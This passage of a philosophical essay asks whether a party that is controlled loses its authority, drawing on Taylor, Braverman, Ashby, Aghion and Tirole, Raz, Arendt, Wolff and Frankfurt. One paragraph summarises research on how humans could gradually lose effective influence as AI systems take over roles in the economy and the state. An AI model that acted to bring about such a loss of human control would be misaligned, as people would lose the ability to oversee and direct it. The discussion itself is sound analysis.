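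Taylor's main example is loading pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel Company at the time of the Spanish-American War. A labourer picked up a block of iron, or pig, weighing about 92 pounds, carried it up a plank and dropped it into a railway wagon. The men in a gang of about 75 each loaded an average of 12.5 long tons a day (a long ton is 2,240 pounds). Taylor concluded that a first-class man should load 47.

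Taylor chose a labourer he called Schmidt, who earned $1.15 a day, and offered him $1.85 if he did exactly as he was told without talking back. A man with a watch stood over Schmidt all day and told him when to pick up a pig of iron and walk, and when to sit and rest. By half past five Schmidt had loaded 47.5 tons. Taylor wrote that Schmidt hardly ever missed this target in the next three years, and that other men learned to reach it. They loaded 3.8 times as much as before for about 1.6 times the pay.

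The gangs worked a ten-hour day, according to American Heritage's *Vell, Den, I Vas A High-priced Man*, so Schmidt would have had to load a pig every 31 seconds. Taylor thought the science of the job lay in the resting. He credited his colleague Carl Barth with the law that a man handling 92-pound pigs can be under load for only 43 per cent of the day, and a man handling half-pigs for 58 per cent. Taylor wrote that without supervision, Schmidt would have exhausted himself by noon. He also claimed that anyone suited to such work was too stupid to understand the word "percentage", and so could never have planned it himself.

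If the story is true, Schmidt came about as close to pure execution as a paid worker can, since he did not even decide when to sit down. But historians have found much wrong with it. In 1974, Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared it with a report that two Bethlehem managers, James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle, had written in June 1899. To set the target, the managers had timed a group of strong men loading at full speed for a short while, scaled the result up to a whole day and taken off about 40 per cent for rest and delays. They had not derived it from a law about rest. American Heritage summed up the historians' finding by calling the story "mainly fiction". In *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, Wrege and Hodgetts (2000) worked almost entirely from primary sources and also found the anecdote erroneous.

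A strong man may still have been able to load 47 tons. Readers doubted the figure in Taylor's own lifetime, and he answered them with more data in a footnote. The planning is the more serious problem for the division argument. If the allowance for rest was a rough deduction made in an office, the managers did not know when a tired man should sit down, and somebody in the field still had to work that out.

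### What the machinists knew

Taylor's account of his earlier career is better evidence of how hard the separation is. In 1878 he joined the machine shop of the Midvale Steel Company, which paid its men by the piece. Taylor wrote that the workmen really ran the shop. They had agreed how fast to do each job, and he estimated that this pace produced about a third of a good day's work. They told every newcomer how much to produce, and drove him out if he produced more.

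When Taylor became a gang boss, he fought the machinists for about three years. He dismissed men, cut the piece rates and trained new hands. The machinists broke their machines and blamed him for overstraining them, until he began to fine the man in charge of any machine that broke. Many of the machines ended up producing twice as much. But Taylor also realised that his men together had at least ten times his knowledge and skill, and that management did not know what a proper day's work was. He began his time studies to find out.

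Before Taylor won, the machinists had effective authority over the pace of work, because their decisions about it were usually followed. The owners still controlled what the shop made. This is consistent with the weak claim, since pace and product are different matters and the owners evidently didn't control the pace. The strong claim is harder to defend, unless deciding how fast to work counts as mere execution. It would be odd to call it that, because the men made the decision together, enforced it on each other and defended it against their employer for years.

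Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, thought Taylor had stated openly what capitalist managers generally try to do. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that management separates the conception of work from its execution. Managers gather the knowledge of a trade, keep it to themselves and use it to control each step of the work, which also lets them hire cheaper, less skilled people. He believed this was happening in offices as well as factories. He thought the separation was possible because one person can carry out an idea that another has conceived, which a spider building its web cannot do.

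Braverman's critics replied with evidence that managers often don't fully separate thinking from execution. Andrew Friedman, an economist, argued in 1977 that firms also use "responsible autonomy", giving workers some discretion and trying to win their loyalty, especially when the workers are hard to replace. The sociologist Michael Burawoy spent ten months in the mid-1970s as a machine operator in a Chicago engine plant, where the operators treated the piece rates as a game. Much like the Midvale machinists, they decided which jobs to hurry and which to take slowly, hid finished pieces to hand in on a bad day, and kept their recorded output below about 140 per cent of the standard so that management wouldn't raise it.

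The critics' evidence counts against the claim that managers always separate conception from execution, or always succeed when they try. It can't show that complete separation is impossible, because a plant with better machines and more supervisors might have come closer to it. Burawoy also thought that the game suited management, because operators absorbed in beating the rate seldom asked who had set it, so their discretion helped to keep them working.

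### How much work there is in an hour

Cornelius Castoriadis, a Greek-French philosopher and a founder of the radical group Socialisme ou Barbarie, thought completely separating thinking from execution could not work even in principle. He regarded the division between directors and "executants" as the fundamental one in modern societies, as he recalled when revising the group's ideas.

Castoriadis (1958), in *On the Content of Socialism*, began with the fact that an employment contract can fix a worker's hours and hourly pay, but not how much work she does in an hour. Employers want more and workers want less, and he thought that only the relative strength of the two sides ever settled the amount, and only until the machinery changed.

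Taylor's followers hoped to find the "one best way" of doing a job scientifically. They broke each operation into small movements, timed different workers making them, picked the most economical version of each and added up the times. Castoriadis objected that these totals hold only under ideal conditions, in which the materials are sound, supplies never run out and nothing breaks. A stopwatch also measures only the time a movement takes, so the engineer has to guess at the effort, which includes attention and thought as well as muscle. And a worker's movements depend on one another, so an engineer can't replace one with a better one and leave the rest unchanged. A gesture that looks wasteful to an engineer may suit that worker's body and habits.

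The objection about ideal conditions matters most for the division argument. When a casting arrives flawed, the instruction card doesn't cover the problem, and someone has to decide what to do. Castoriadis concluded that management depends on the initiative it tries to exclude, and that modern societies function "only in spite of their own norms". He also cited industrial sociologists who found that groups of workers often work better when management leaves them alone.

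If he was right, workers should be able to cripple an organisation by doing exactly what it tells them. The New York Review of Books has listed this tactic, called working to rule, with sabotage of efficiency planners' schemes as a form of "efficiency resistance". In July 1968, the new American air traffic controllers' union, PATCO, told its members to keep strictly to the official minimum distances between aircraft. Controllers had been letting planes fly closer together in busy periods. Once they followed the rules, flights were delayed on a large scale, especially around New York, although nobody had disobeyed an order.

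The delays show that normal traffic had depended on decisions that the written rules excluded. They are poor evidence of how much, because the controllers wanted delays and could pick the slowest procedure the rules allowed. The distances may also have been too large for the traffic of 1968. In that case, a better rule could have kept the planes moving without leaving anything more to the controllers' judgement, and Taylor would have said that the planners needed to do their job properly.

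### Eight disturbances and two responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what better rules can achieve. Suppose a current can push a ship to the right of its heading by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 8, and the helmsman's instructions allow him only two responses: do nothing or turn 4 degrees to the left. If he does nothing about pushes of 1 to 4 degrees and turns for pushes of 5 to 8, the ship always ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees off. This reduces eight possible results to four, and no other rule for choosing between the two responses would leave fewer.

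If the helmsman made the same response every time, each of the eight pushes would leave the ship on a different heading. He has only two responses, so he must use at least one of them for four or more pushes, and each of those pushes leaves the ship on a different heading. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c outcomes remain possible. With four responses he could reduce the possible headings to two, and he needs eight to hold the ship on one.

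Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, presented this as a game between two players and a table of results. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The regulator, here the helmsman, sees which disturbance has occurred and then makes one response to it.
- The disturbance and the response together determine the outcome.
- No single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances.

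The assumption that outcomes never repeat is the most likely to fail in practice. Suppose the owner doesn't care about the difference between 1 and 2 degrees, or between 3 and 4, and so on up the scale. Then each response gives every outcome twice, and the minimum falls from four to 8/(2 × 2) = 2. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this kind of reduction "buffering". A tortoise's shell works the same way, so the tortoise doesn't need a separate defence against every sort of bite.

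The law helps explain why Bethlehem suited Taylor's example. The man with the watch needed only two commands, "walk" and "rest", because the pigs of iron were much alike and the plank stayed where it was. Taylor had also reduced the variation among the men by selecting them. He estimated that only about one in eight of the original gang could do the work. In machine shops, by contrast, the planning records filled thousands of pages, as Taylor wrote in another footnote.

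The law requires eight responses to eight disturbances, but all eight could be written as instructions in the planning room. Ashby's own analysis favours the division argument in one respect. He imagined a controller who chooses the target and a regulator who must obey her. If the regulator can cancel every disturbance, the controller has complete control over the outcome. The regulator makes all the responses but has no say over the target, like the autopilot that serves the ship's master.

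A controller who also chooses the responses has a harder task. In an exercise by Ashby, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) Ten signallers bring him intelligence, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. That makes 576,000 bits a day, against the enemy's ten million. In a further exercise, the general has perfect intelligence but can dictate only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. His orders could then match less than 4 per cent of the enemy's variety. His officers have to deal with the rest without asking him, as the captain at the bridge did under mission command.

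Ashby wrote that Hitler's power as a regulator was only that of one man, although people often called his control over Germany total. This seems to overlook Ashby's own obedient regulator, since a dictator whose officials pursue his targets can determine far more than he could alone. In that case, however, the officials work out the responses.

The captain would still need judgement even if the general wrote detailed orders in advance, as a supporter of the division argument might suggest. "If the enemy crosses the ford, send half the company there" leaves the captain less to decide than an order to protect the withdrawal, and perhaps enough such orders would seem to leave him nothing. But he would have to judge whether the three men he can see in the water are a crossing or a patrol. If another order defined a crossing, he would have to apply that one too. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique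 of Pure Reason* (1781) that rules for applying rules would themselves require judgement, so judgement cannot consist entirely of rules.

This regress is the best argument that thinking and execution can't be fully separated in a person who follows instructions, because understanding an instruction is already a kind of thinking. It doesn't apply to the autopilot, because nothing in the mechanism has to interpret "050 degrees". A habit can be nearly as automatic. Taylor expected Schmidt to acquire the habit of resting at the right moments, so that he would no longer have to be told. Thinking and execution can therefore be fully separated where a mechanism or a fixed habit can do the job. But a machine that could do the captain's job might have to be so sophisticated that it would be deciding things itself, so being able to build one wouldn't obviously help the division argument.

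For the critics' argument to work, the thinking has to settle something the controller left open, and not all execution involves that kind of thinking. A clerk who rejects applications that arrive after Friday has to think a little to understand the rule and read the postmark, but hardly anyone would say that she decides who gets rejected. A captain choosing how many men to send to a ford does settle something, because two sensible officers might send different numbers.

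### Thirty students and one teacher

A controller who can't match the variety of the people under her has to reduce it or leave them some decisions. Glanville's *The Value of being Unmanageable* illustrates this with a classroom example credited to a 1979 work by Robinson. If every human brain can be in V states, a class of n students can be in Vⁿ combinations of states. If V were only 10, thirty students would have 10³⁰ combinations, and their teacher would have ten states with which to respond.

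Glanville argued that to control a class, the teacher must reduce its variety to that of one brain. Old-fashioned schools did this with uniforms, classes of a single age and sex, and rows of desks that faced the front. Only the student the teacher picked to answer could talk. More modern schools let students control one another in changing groups. A teacher can also accept that the class is beyond her control and see what happens. Glanville thought it unethical to reduce people's variety unless they all agreed, as musicians do for the length of a performance.

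The teacher's task is easier than the huge number suggests, because most of what goes on in thirty heads doesn't affect her goal. During a fire drill she wants everybody out of the building, and she can get that without having a response to each student's daydream. In Ashby's terms, many states of the class lead to the same outcome. How much she has to suppress, and how much she can leave alone, depends on how much she wants to determine.

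Some aims can't be achieved by suppression. Suppose a teacher wants each student to write an original poem. She can set the length, the subject and the deadline, and she can keep the students in at lunch until they finish. If she also dictates the words, the poems are no longer theirs and she has failed. She controls whether they write, but her goal requires them to decide what to write. Their decisions serve a goal that someone else chose, but it would be very strange to describe the students as doing only execution.

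She could reduce the mismatch by hiring assistants. Ten assistants would add ten brains, but they would have to decide which student to help and whom to tell off. If they referred every such question to her, she would be no better off.

Students who whisper at the back of the room may also be beyond her control but, like the escaped prisoner, they gain no authority from that. The poets do have some authority, because she has asked them to choose the words and will accept their choice.

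### When the boss doesn't know

Someone with the right to make every decision may still accept another person's choice because she knows too little to make her own. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this mathematically in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, which is effective control over decisions and closely resembles what this report calls effective authority.

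In the model, a principal hires an agent to find and carry out a project, and she keeps formal authority. (Economists call anyone who acts for somebody else an agent, whether or not he can sign contracts for her.) There are at least three possible projects, and at first they all look alike. One is the best for her and one is the best for him, and these may be the same project. At least one project would be very harmful to her, and at least one would be very harmful to him. Both investigate. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent has probability e of learning the same, and otherwise also learns nothing. A higher probability takes more effort.

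There are then three possibilities:

- The principal is informed. She picks her own favourite, whatever the agent has proposed.
- Only the agent is informed. He proposes his favourite, and she accepts it.
- Neither is informed, and they do nothing.

In the model, accepting the agent's proposal is the principal's best choice. If she rejected it and picked a project herself, she would be picking blindly from a set that contains a disaster, and if she did nothing, she would gain nothing. The agent's favourite project may not be hers, but Aghion and Tirole assume that the principal's and agent's interests overlap enough for it to benefit her on average. So she approves it, and he has real authority although she still has the right to decide.

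How hard he looks depends on how likely she is to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole leave the cost of effort general, but a simple version makes the result easy to see. Suppose the agent gains 1 when his project goes ahead, gains nothing otherwise, and pays e²/2 for his effort. His project goes ahead only if he is informed and she isn't, which has probability (1 − E)e. His expected payoff is therefore

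(1 − E)e − e²/2

An extra unit of effort raises the expected gain by 1 − E and the cost by e. He does best where these are equal, so he sets e = 1 − E. His choice then prevails with probability e(1 − E) = (1 − E)².

| Principal is informed (E) | Agent's effort (e) | Agent's choice prevails | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

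When E doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the agent loses about two-thirds of his real authority. Part of this loss is direct, because the principal is informed more often and picks her own project. If he had kept working as hard as before, his choice would still have prevailed with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The probability falls further, to 0.16, because he has less reason to look for a good project when she will probably ignore it.

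This loss of initiative can cancel much of what the principal gains from being better informed. Suppose her favourite project is worth 1 to her and his is worth 0.9 to her. Before accounting for her own investigation, she can expect 0.3 + 0.49 × 0.9 = 0.741 at E = 0.3 and 0.6 + 0.16 × 0.9 = 0.744 at E = 0.6. Doubling her chance of being informed raises her expected gain by only 0.003. If his favourite were worth only 0.5 to her, the same change would raise her expected gain from 0.545 to 0.68, which might well justify the extra investigation.

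Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases in which everyone knows beforehand what the wrong action is, such as a manager embezzling from the company. In those cases, closer supervision makes the agent behave better. But when part of the agent's job is to find out what the right action is, supervision can discourage him from looking. This helps to explain why timing workers with a stopwatch might improve the loading of pig iron, where the right action is already known, but ruin a research department.

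The principal in the model may also have some power even when she knows nothing about the projects. Aghion and Tirole admit in a footnote that her formal authority becomes useless only because of the payoffs they chose. Suppose one of the projects the agent might favour would lose her money, and he can prove which one. She can then refuse to approve any proposal until he shows that it isn't the losing project. A shipowner who can't read a weather chart can likewise refuse to approve a route until the master shows that it avoids the storm.

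The model is theoretical, and the paper offers only some suggestive evidence from real firms. For example, head offices tend to delegate purchasing and manufacturing while keeping control of long-term investment. But the paper gives familiar reasons for a superior's ignorance. She may have too many subordinates, or the decision may be too urgent for her to study. The shipowner who is asleep when the master alters course at three in the morning is in the same position.

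A supporter of the division argument can object that the agent only makes suggestions, and that the principal decides each time she says yes. That is formally correct. But if she would have approved whatever he proposed, his choice completely explains why the company built one factory rather than another, and her approval explains none of it. He has effective authority, which control reduces by degrees while her right to overrule him stays the same. At E = 0 his choice would always prevail and at E = 1 it never would, and there is no point in between where he switches from deciding to merely executing.

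## What authority is: a fact, a right or self-government

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal keeps the right to decide, but her agent's choice often prevails. An economist can say that each has a kind of authority. Someone making the division argument can't stop there, because its conclusion is that the controlled party has no authority over the matter, and the agent has either a good deal or none, depending on what "authority" means.

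The strength of the argument that being controlled takes away a party's authority depends on whether authority is a fact about whose decisions people follow, a right or power to change what they ought to do, or a form of self-government.

### A gunman and a kidnapped judge

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, imagined a thief demanding his wallet at gunpoint. The thief can force him to hand over the money but has no right to it. By contrast, people ordinarily think the government has a right to tax them, even when they cheat on their taxes. Wolff remarked that nobody speaks of "cheating" a thief.

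A party can also keep its authority after losing control. Suppose kidnappers seize a judge on her way to court and lock her in a cellar. They decide when she eats and sleeps, and she can't get anybody to do anything. But she is still a judge. Her appointment hasn't ended, the kidnappers can't try her cases, and she can return to court if she escapes.

| | Has authority | Has no authority |
|---|---|---|
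| **Has control** | A judge whose court officers carry out her orders | A gunman who makes a passer-by hand over his wallet |
| **Has no control** | A judge locked in a cellar by kidnappers | A spectator in court who thinks the defendant should go free |

Since there is an example for every cell, neither control nor authority guarantees the other. But critics of the division argument need more than this, because the table sorts people by whether they control somebody else, while the argument is about people who are controlled. The kidnapped judge is the only example of someone who clearly has authority while somebody controls her. Her captors control where she sleeps, not how her trials end, so she is a counterexample to the strong claim but doesn't test the weak one.

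The table is also based on the assumption that authority is something like a right. If having authority just means being obeyed, the gunman has it and the kidnapped judge has lost hers.

### Whose orders people follow

The German sociologist Max Weber defined *Herrschaft*, which translators call "domination" or "authority", as the chance that a given group of people will obey a command. To explain why they obey, he distinguished three grounds on which people accept somebody's rule as legitimate. They may obey a king because their parents obeyed his father, a prophet because of his extraordinary personal qualities, or a tax inspector because the law gives her the job.

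Weber was asking what people believe, and they could be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls a state a *de facto* authority when it keeps order and people generally obey its commands because many of them, or an important group such as officials, think it has the right to rule. This belief separates the tax inspector from the gunman, whose victim obeys without it. The gunman has effective authority only in the broader sense that people usually do what he tells them.

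Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. She will accept it if she understands it, believes it fits the organisation's purpose, finds it compatible with her own interests and is able to carry it out. In practice she seldom checks these conditions, because most orders fall within what Barnard called a "zone of indifference". A clerk whose manager tells her to move to another desk will probably do it. If he tells her to falsify a customer's bill, she may refuse, and then his order has no authority, whatever his rank.

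For Barnard, the controlled party decides whether the controller has any authority. This does not give the critics all they want, because deciding whether to accept an order is different from deciding the matter it concerns. The clerk stopped one order by refusing to falsify the bill, but her manager can give the job to someone else or do it himself. Like the rowers in Burroughs's lifeboat, she can withhold her cooperation without having any say over what happens next.

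If authority is a matter of whose choice prevails, the division argument is fairly strong, but it shows only that control reduces authority by degree, which is much less than the weak claim asserts. Suppose a ship meets 50 storms in ten years. The owner dictates the route in 10 of them, and the master's own choice prevails in the other 40. Each further intervention would leave the master with less effective authority, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, but only an owner who intervened every time would leave him with none.

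Even the gradual version depends on defining authority by whose choice prevails rather than by whose orders people obey. The master got the owner to send the ship to Antwerp by exaggerating the queues at Rotterdam, and everyone followed the owner's order. By Weber's definition, the owner had authority over the choice of port, although the master was controlling him in that matter. If effective authority requires that one's own will prevail, the master had it.

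### Powers and liabilities

The American law professor Wesley Hohfeld complained in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. He called one of them a *power*, the ability to change somebody's legal position by a voluntary act. A person whose position can be changed this way has a *liability*, which in this sense may be welcome. If one person can't change another's position, the first has a *disability* and the second has an *immunity*.

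For example, a landowner writes to a neighbour offering to sell him a field for $10,000. The neighbour can post a letter of acceptance, which obliges the owner to sell and the neighbour to pay. The neighbour therefore has a power, and the owner has the matching liability. Hohfeld reckoned that if the field is worth $15,000, the power is worth about $5,000. But the owner can normally withdraw the offer before the neighbour accepts. Until one of them acts, each has a power over the other concerning the same sale, although neither can order the other to do anything.

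Powers can also form a chain. Suppose a court orders a sheriff, by writ, to sell a debtor's land. The court has a power over the sheriff, because its writ puts him under a duty. The sheriff has a power over the debtor, because the sale ends the debtor's ownership. If the law exempts the debtor's house from such sales, the debtor has an immunity with respect to the house. Being subject to the court doesn't reduce the sheriff's power over the debtor. He couldn't sell the land without the writ, much as an agent couldn't bind her principal if she didn't work for him.

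If authority is a power of this kind, the strong claim is false, because the sheriff is under one party's power and holds power over another. The weak claim is harder to refute. The court's goal governs whether the land is sold, and the sheriff's act transfers it, but the writ leaves him nothing to decide. Hohfeld distinguished having a power from being free to use it. A landowner who has promised one neighbour never to sell to another may still be able to transfer the land, though doing so would break his promise. The sheriff, by contrast, isn't free to leave his power unused. Authority under the working definition requires a decision of one's own, so a Hohfeldian power isn't enough.

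### Orders that replace other reasons

A moral version of Hohfeld's power would change what people ought to do, whatever the law says. But a gunman also changes what his victim has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the philosopher David Estlund in which a dictator's child gives an order, and his father's government will respond with violence if people disobey. They have an excellent reason to obey, but few people would say the child has authority over them. An account of authority as a normative power has to explain what is special about the reasons that authoritative orders give.

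The best-known explanation comes from the Israeli legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he described the problem as whether a person could ever be justified in subjecting his will to somebody else's. His answer begins with the idea that an authoritative order is a *pre-emptive* reason, which combines a reason to do whatever the order says with a reason not to act on certain other considerations for or against doing it.

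Suppose a ship's mate thinks the case for going north of a storm has a weight of 6 and the case for going south a weight of 5. The master orders her to go south. If his order were an ordinary reason with a weight of 2, south would win by 7 to 6. If the case for going north had a weight of 8, north would win by 8 to 7, and she should disobey. On Raz's view, the order replaces considerations like fuel and weather instead of being added to them, because the master has already taken them into account. She should therefore go south in both cases.

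An order replaces only some considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager with authority to assign tasks. An employee can't refuse a task on the grounds that another would be more efficient, but she may be able to refuse it because it is dangerous or immoral.

Raz also explained when somebody's orders are reasons of this kind. According to his *normal justification thesis*, the usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by treating the first person's directives as binding than by relying on his own judgement. Suppose that on ten foggy nights the mate would pick the safe channel seven times on her own, and the master would pick it nine times. She already has reason to keep the ship off the rocks, and she will do so more often by following his orders.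 If she obeyed only when she agreed with him, she would steer where she would have steered anyway, and would be right on seven nights.

Authority therefore varies with the person and the subject. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be under the government's authority on the safety of drugs. The same reasoning applies to a shipowner who can dictate the ship's route but knows little about storms. The ship's master would do worse by following the owner's directions than by using his own judgement, while the owner would do better by accepting the master's word that the ship must wait. So by Raz's test, the master seems to have authority on questions about storms over the person who controls him, which would refute the weak claim.

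That counterexample may rely on a test that is too easy to pass. Stephen Darwall objected that a good financial adviser would also pass Raz's test, because her client would make more money by following her instructions. Yet the client isn't answerable to her if he ignores them. Raz replied that having the power to impose duties is different from having a right to be obeyed. Raz could also say that people are free not to pursue financial gain, so the adviser is only telling her client what to do if he wants to be richer. That answer also helps in the master's case, since the owner isn't free to stop caring whether the crew drown.

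A story that Thomas Christiano adapted from Bernard Williams is more troubling for Raz. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He takes the job because he would be worse at it than anyone else, and by doing as they direct he slows production. George follows his own reasons better by obeying, so on Raz's account the Nazis seem to have authority over him, which is absurd. Nathan Adams proposes that an authority must also be sufficiently trustworthy and accept responsibility for how its orders affect other people. Some condition like this seems necessary, and a competent ship's master could easily meet it.

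### The judge who rules as she is told

A clearer test of the weak claim doesn't require a theory of when power is justified. Suppose a gang blackmails a judge into ruling against a family in a dispute over the land they live on. She would otherwise have ruled for the family. The gang's goal determined the outcome, and she reliably serves that goal, so the gang controls her by the division argument's standards.

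She still has legal authority over the case. The family must leave because she has ruled against them, unless another court overturns the ruling. A letter from the gang ordering them to leave would not have obliged them to go. If she had defied the gang and ruled for the family, that ruling would also have been binding. The gang controls the outcome of the case but the judge has authority over it, so the weak claim is false if authority is a normative power.

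The argument goes wrong here because it uses "settle" in two senses. The gang settles what the judge will say, and her ruling settles who may live on the land. Two conflicting decisions can't both settle a matter in the same sense, but the premise about control uses the first sense and the premise about authority uses the second.

A supporter of the argument can object that the decision wasn't her own, so she had no more authority than a loudspeaker. But she chose to keep her secret rather than rule honestly, and people can rightly blame her for that choice. The gang's plan also works only if she keeps her authority while being blackmailed. They blackmailed her rather than the court cleaner because she can decide who gets the land.

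The supporter is right that such authority may be worth very little to the person who has it. A whole population could end up in the same position without any blackmailer. Chin and colleagues summarise a 2025 paper by Kulveit and co-authors on how humans could gradually lose influence to artificial intelligence. As AI takes over more roles, the economy, culture and states could each drift away from what people want, leaving them "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could happen without anyone repealing a law. Shareholders might still elect directors, and ministers might still sign legally binding orders that AI systems had drafted, but people would have very little effective authority.

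Chin and colleagues add that people could lose control in this way without AI gaining it. So the loss wouldn't show that AI had acquired authority, just as kidnapping a judge doesn't give her captors judicial authority. But losing control might eventually also weaken the ministers' moral claim to be obeyed. Raz thought that governments owe their authority largely to their ability to coordinate what people do, and a ministry that could no longer coordinate anything would lose that justification even if it kept its legal powers.

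### Neither force nor argument

In "What Is Authority?", an essay in *Between Past and Future*, Hannah Arendt (1961) argued that authority demands obedience but excludes both force and persuasion. When a ruler uses force, his authority has already failed. When he argues, he treats the other person as an equal and sets his authority aside. In a relationship of authority, both the one who commands and the one who obeys recognise the hierarchy as right and know their places in it.

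A shipowner who wants the master to go south could tell him to, and the master might comply because he thinks the owner is entitled to decide. The owner could also threaten to dismiss him, or show him the forecasts and convince him. If the owner can reliably get his way by any of these means, he has control over the route. But Arendt would say he has authority only if he needs neither a threat nor an argument. An owner who installs cameras and fines the master for every detour may increase his control while his authority is collapsing.

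The Roman Senate shows the opposite combination. Cicero wrote that in Rome power lay with the people and authority with the Senate. For much of the republic, the Senate's formal role was to advise magistrates, but they seldom felt free to ignore its advice.

Arendt's definition is strict. A judge doesn't lose her authority over a trial when court officers remove a man who is shouting. Her authority has failed with him, but the lawyers, the jury and the officers still act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists being justified in enforcing one's directives as one meaning of political authority among philosophers. Arendt's claim is more plausible as an account of why somebody complies on a particular occasion than of who has authority in general.

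Arendt's description of hierarchy matters more for the division argument. She compared authoritarian government to a pyramid. Its authority comes from a source outside it, such as divine or natural law, and filters down from the top, so each layer has some authority but less than the one above. She sharply distinguished this from tyranny, where it is as if all the layers in between had been destroyed. One ruler remains above people who are equally powerless, and he follows his own will and interest instead of a law that binds him too.

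The strong claim fits Arendt's tyranny well but her pyramid badly. A bishop in the middle of the pyramid answers to the pope, and his place in the hierarchy gives him authority over his priests. Arendt was describing a historical form of authority, modelled on the medieval Church, that she believed the modern world had lost, so her pyramid is not evidence of how modern firms or armies work. But it does show that people have understood subordination as a source of authority for those in the middle.

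### Giving orders to oneself

Most of the people in these examples have authority over somebody else. A supporter of the division argument may care more about whether the controlled party governs herself. Wolff called self-government autonomy and thought it incompatible with obeying anyone's authority. He used "authority" only for the right to command and be obeyed, but his argument also applies to a person's authority over her own conduct.

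Wolff began with the idea that people who can choose and reason have an obligation to take responsibility for what they do. That means finding out the facts, examining their motives and making the final decision about how to act. An autonomous person may do what somebody else tells her to do, but never because she was told to. Yet obeying an authority means doing what it says because it says so. Therefore nobody can fulfil the obligation to be autonomous and also accept a duty to obey the state. Wolff concluded that, if people always have an obligation to be as autonomous as possible, no state has legitimate authority.

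Wolff accepted that people can have good reason to do what they are ordered to do. If the captain of a sinking ship is directing people to the lifeboats, a passenger may decide to do as he says, since disobeying would cause confusion. She would do the same if another passenger were giving the orders and the others were following them. She is acting on her own judgement about what will save lives, so by Wolff's definition she is not obeying the captain.

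The least convincing part of the argument is the claim that people are obliged to be autonomous at all times. Wolff admitted that it can be reasonable to follow whatever treatment a doctor prescribes, and he counted this as giving up some autonomy. If giving up some autonomy can be reasonable in medicine, he needs a further reason why it could never be reasonable in politics.

*The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* explains that Raz didn't deny that autonomy has the moral importance Wolff gave it, but argued that it is compatible with authority. The mate who knows that the master picks the safe channel more often than she does can decide to follow his orders in fog. She still uses her own judgement, but about whom to follow instead of where to steer. She can also refuse an order to steer for rocks she can plainly see, because looking out for obvious mistakes doesn't require her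 to work out the right course every time. Raz also allowed that some decisions are better left to the person concerned. Government psychologists might choose better friends for a man than he would, but it is more important that he choose them himself.

This is a good reply to the claim that autonomy and obedience are incompatible. It won't satisfy someone who thinks each decision must be the person's own, since the mate steers south on nights when she would have gone north.

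Pettit demands less of citizens, because he thinks a state's legitimacy gives them no general duty to obey its laws. In his view, everyone, including foreign residents, should obey fair laws because the laws are fair or because others rely on them. Legitimacy adds an obligation to oppose unjust laws only by means the system allows, such as elections, court cases and civil disobedience. A citizen can accept that obligation and still judge every law for herself.

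If Wolff is right, though, the division argument's conclusion is true of everyone who accepts an order as binding, because they have handed over the decision about what to do. But they hand it over whether or not the person who gave the order controls anyone. For example, a nun who eats no beef only because Saint Benedict's rule forbids it is doing what he said because he said it, even though he died in the sixth century and controls nobody.

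People under control may keep their autonomy in Wolff's sense. A man with a gun pointed at him weighs losing his wallet against losing his life. His options are terrible, but he judges for himself which to take, and he doesn't think he has a duty to obey. A contented citizen who pays her taxes simply because the law tells her to gives up more autonomy than he does.

It is strange to call a man at gunpoint self-governing, so a supporter of the division argument could reasonably want a broader idea of self-government that threats and deception would violate. Under this idea, neither the robbed man nor the shipowner whom the master deceives about the queues would be self-governing. The shipowner obeys no one, but he hardly governs his own choice of port. But this would not be true of everyone under control. The drinker who freely lets his friend decide each evening whether he may have his key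 is under her control for the night, though she neither threatens nor deceives him.

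## Whether a standing power to override cancels authority

The drinker must give a day's notice to get his key back, so he can't overrule his friend on the night she refuses him. Most people who answer to someone else have less protection from being overruled. A shipowner who has left the route to the ship's master for twenty years may still be able to phone tomorrow and dictate it. Defenders of the division argument can say that such a master only had permission to choose the route, which the owner could withdraw at any time, and never had authority over it.

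This is their best remaining claim, because it would also answer the example of the restaurant buyer. Her choice of oven refutes the weak claim unless she lacked authority just because the owner could have phoned to overrule her. It doesn't help the critics to point out that owners seldom phone, since the claim is about what owners could do.

### A controller who never has to act

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt invented a controller whose power is complete but unused. Frankfurt wanted to refute the principle that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) imagined that a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black would rather keep this hidden, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will make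 him do what Black wants, by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Black can tell in time because Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other.

Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is fully responsible, since he would have acted the same way if Black had not been there. But Frankfurt also wrote that what Jones does "is not up to him", because Black would have allowed nothing else.

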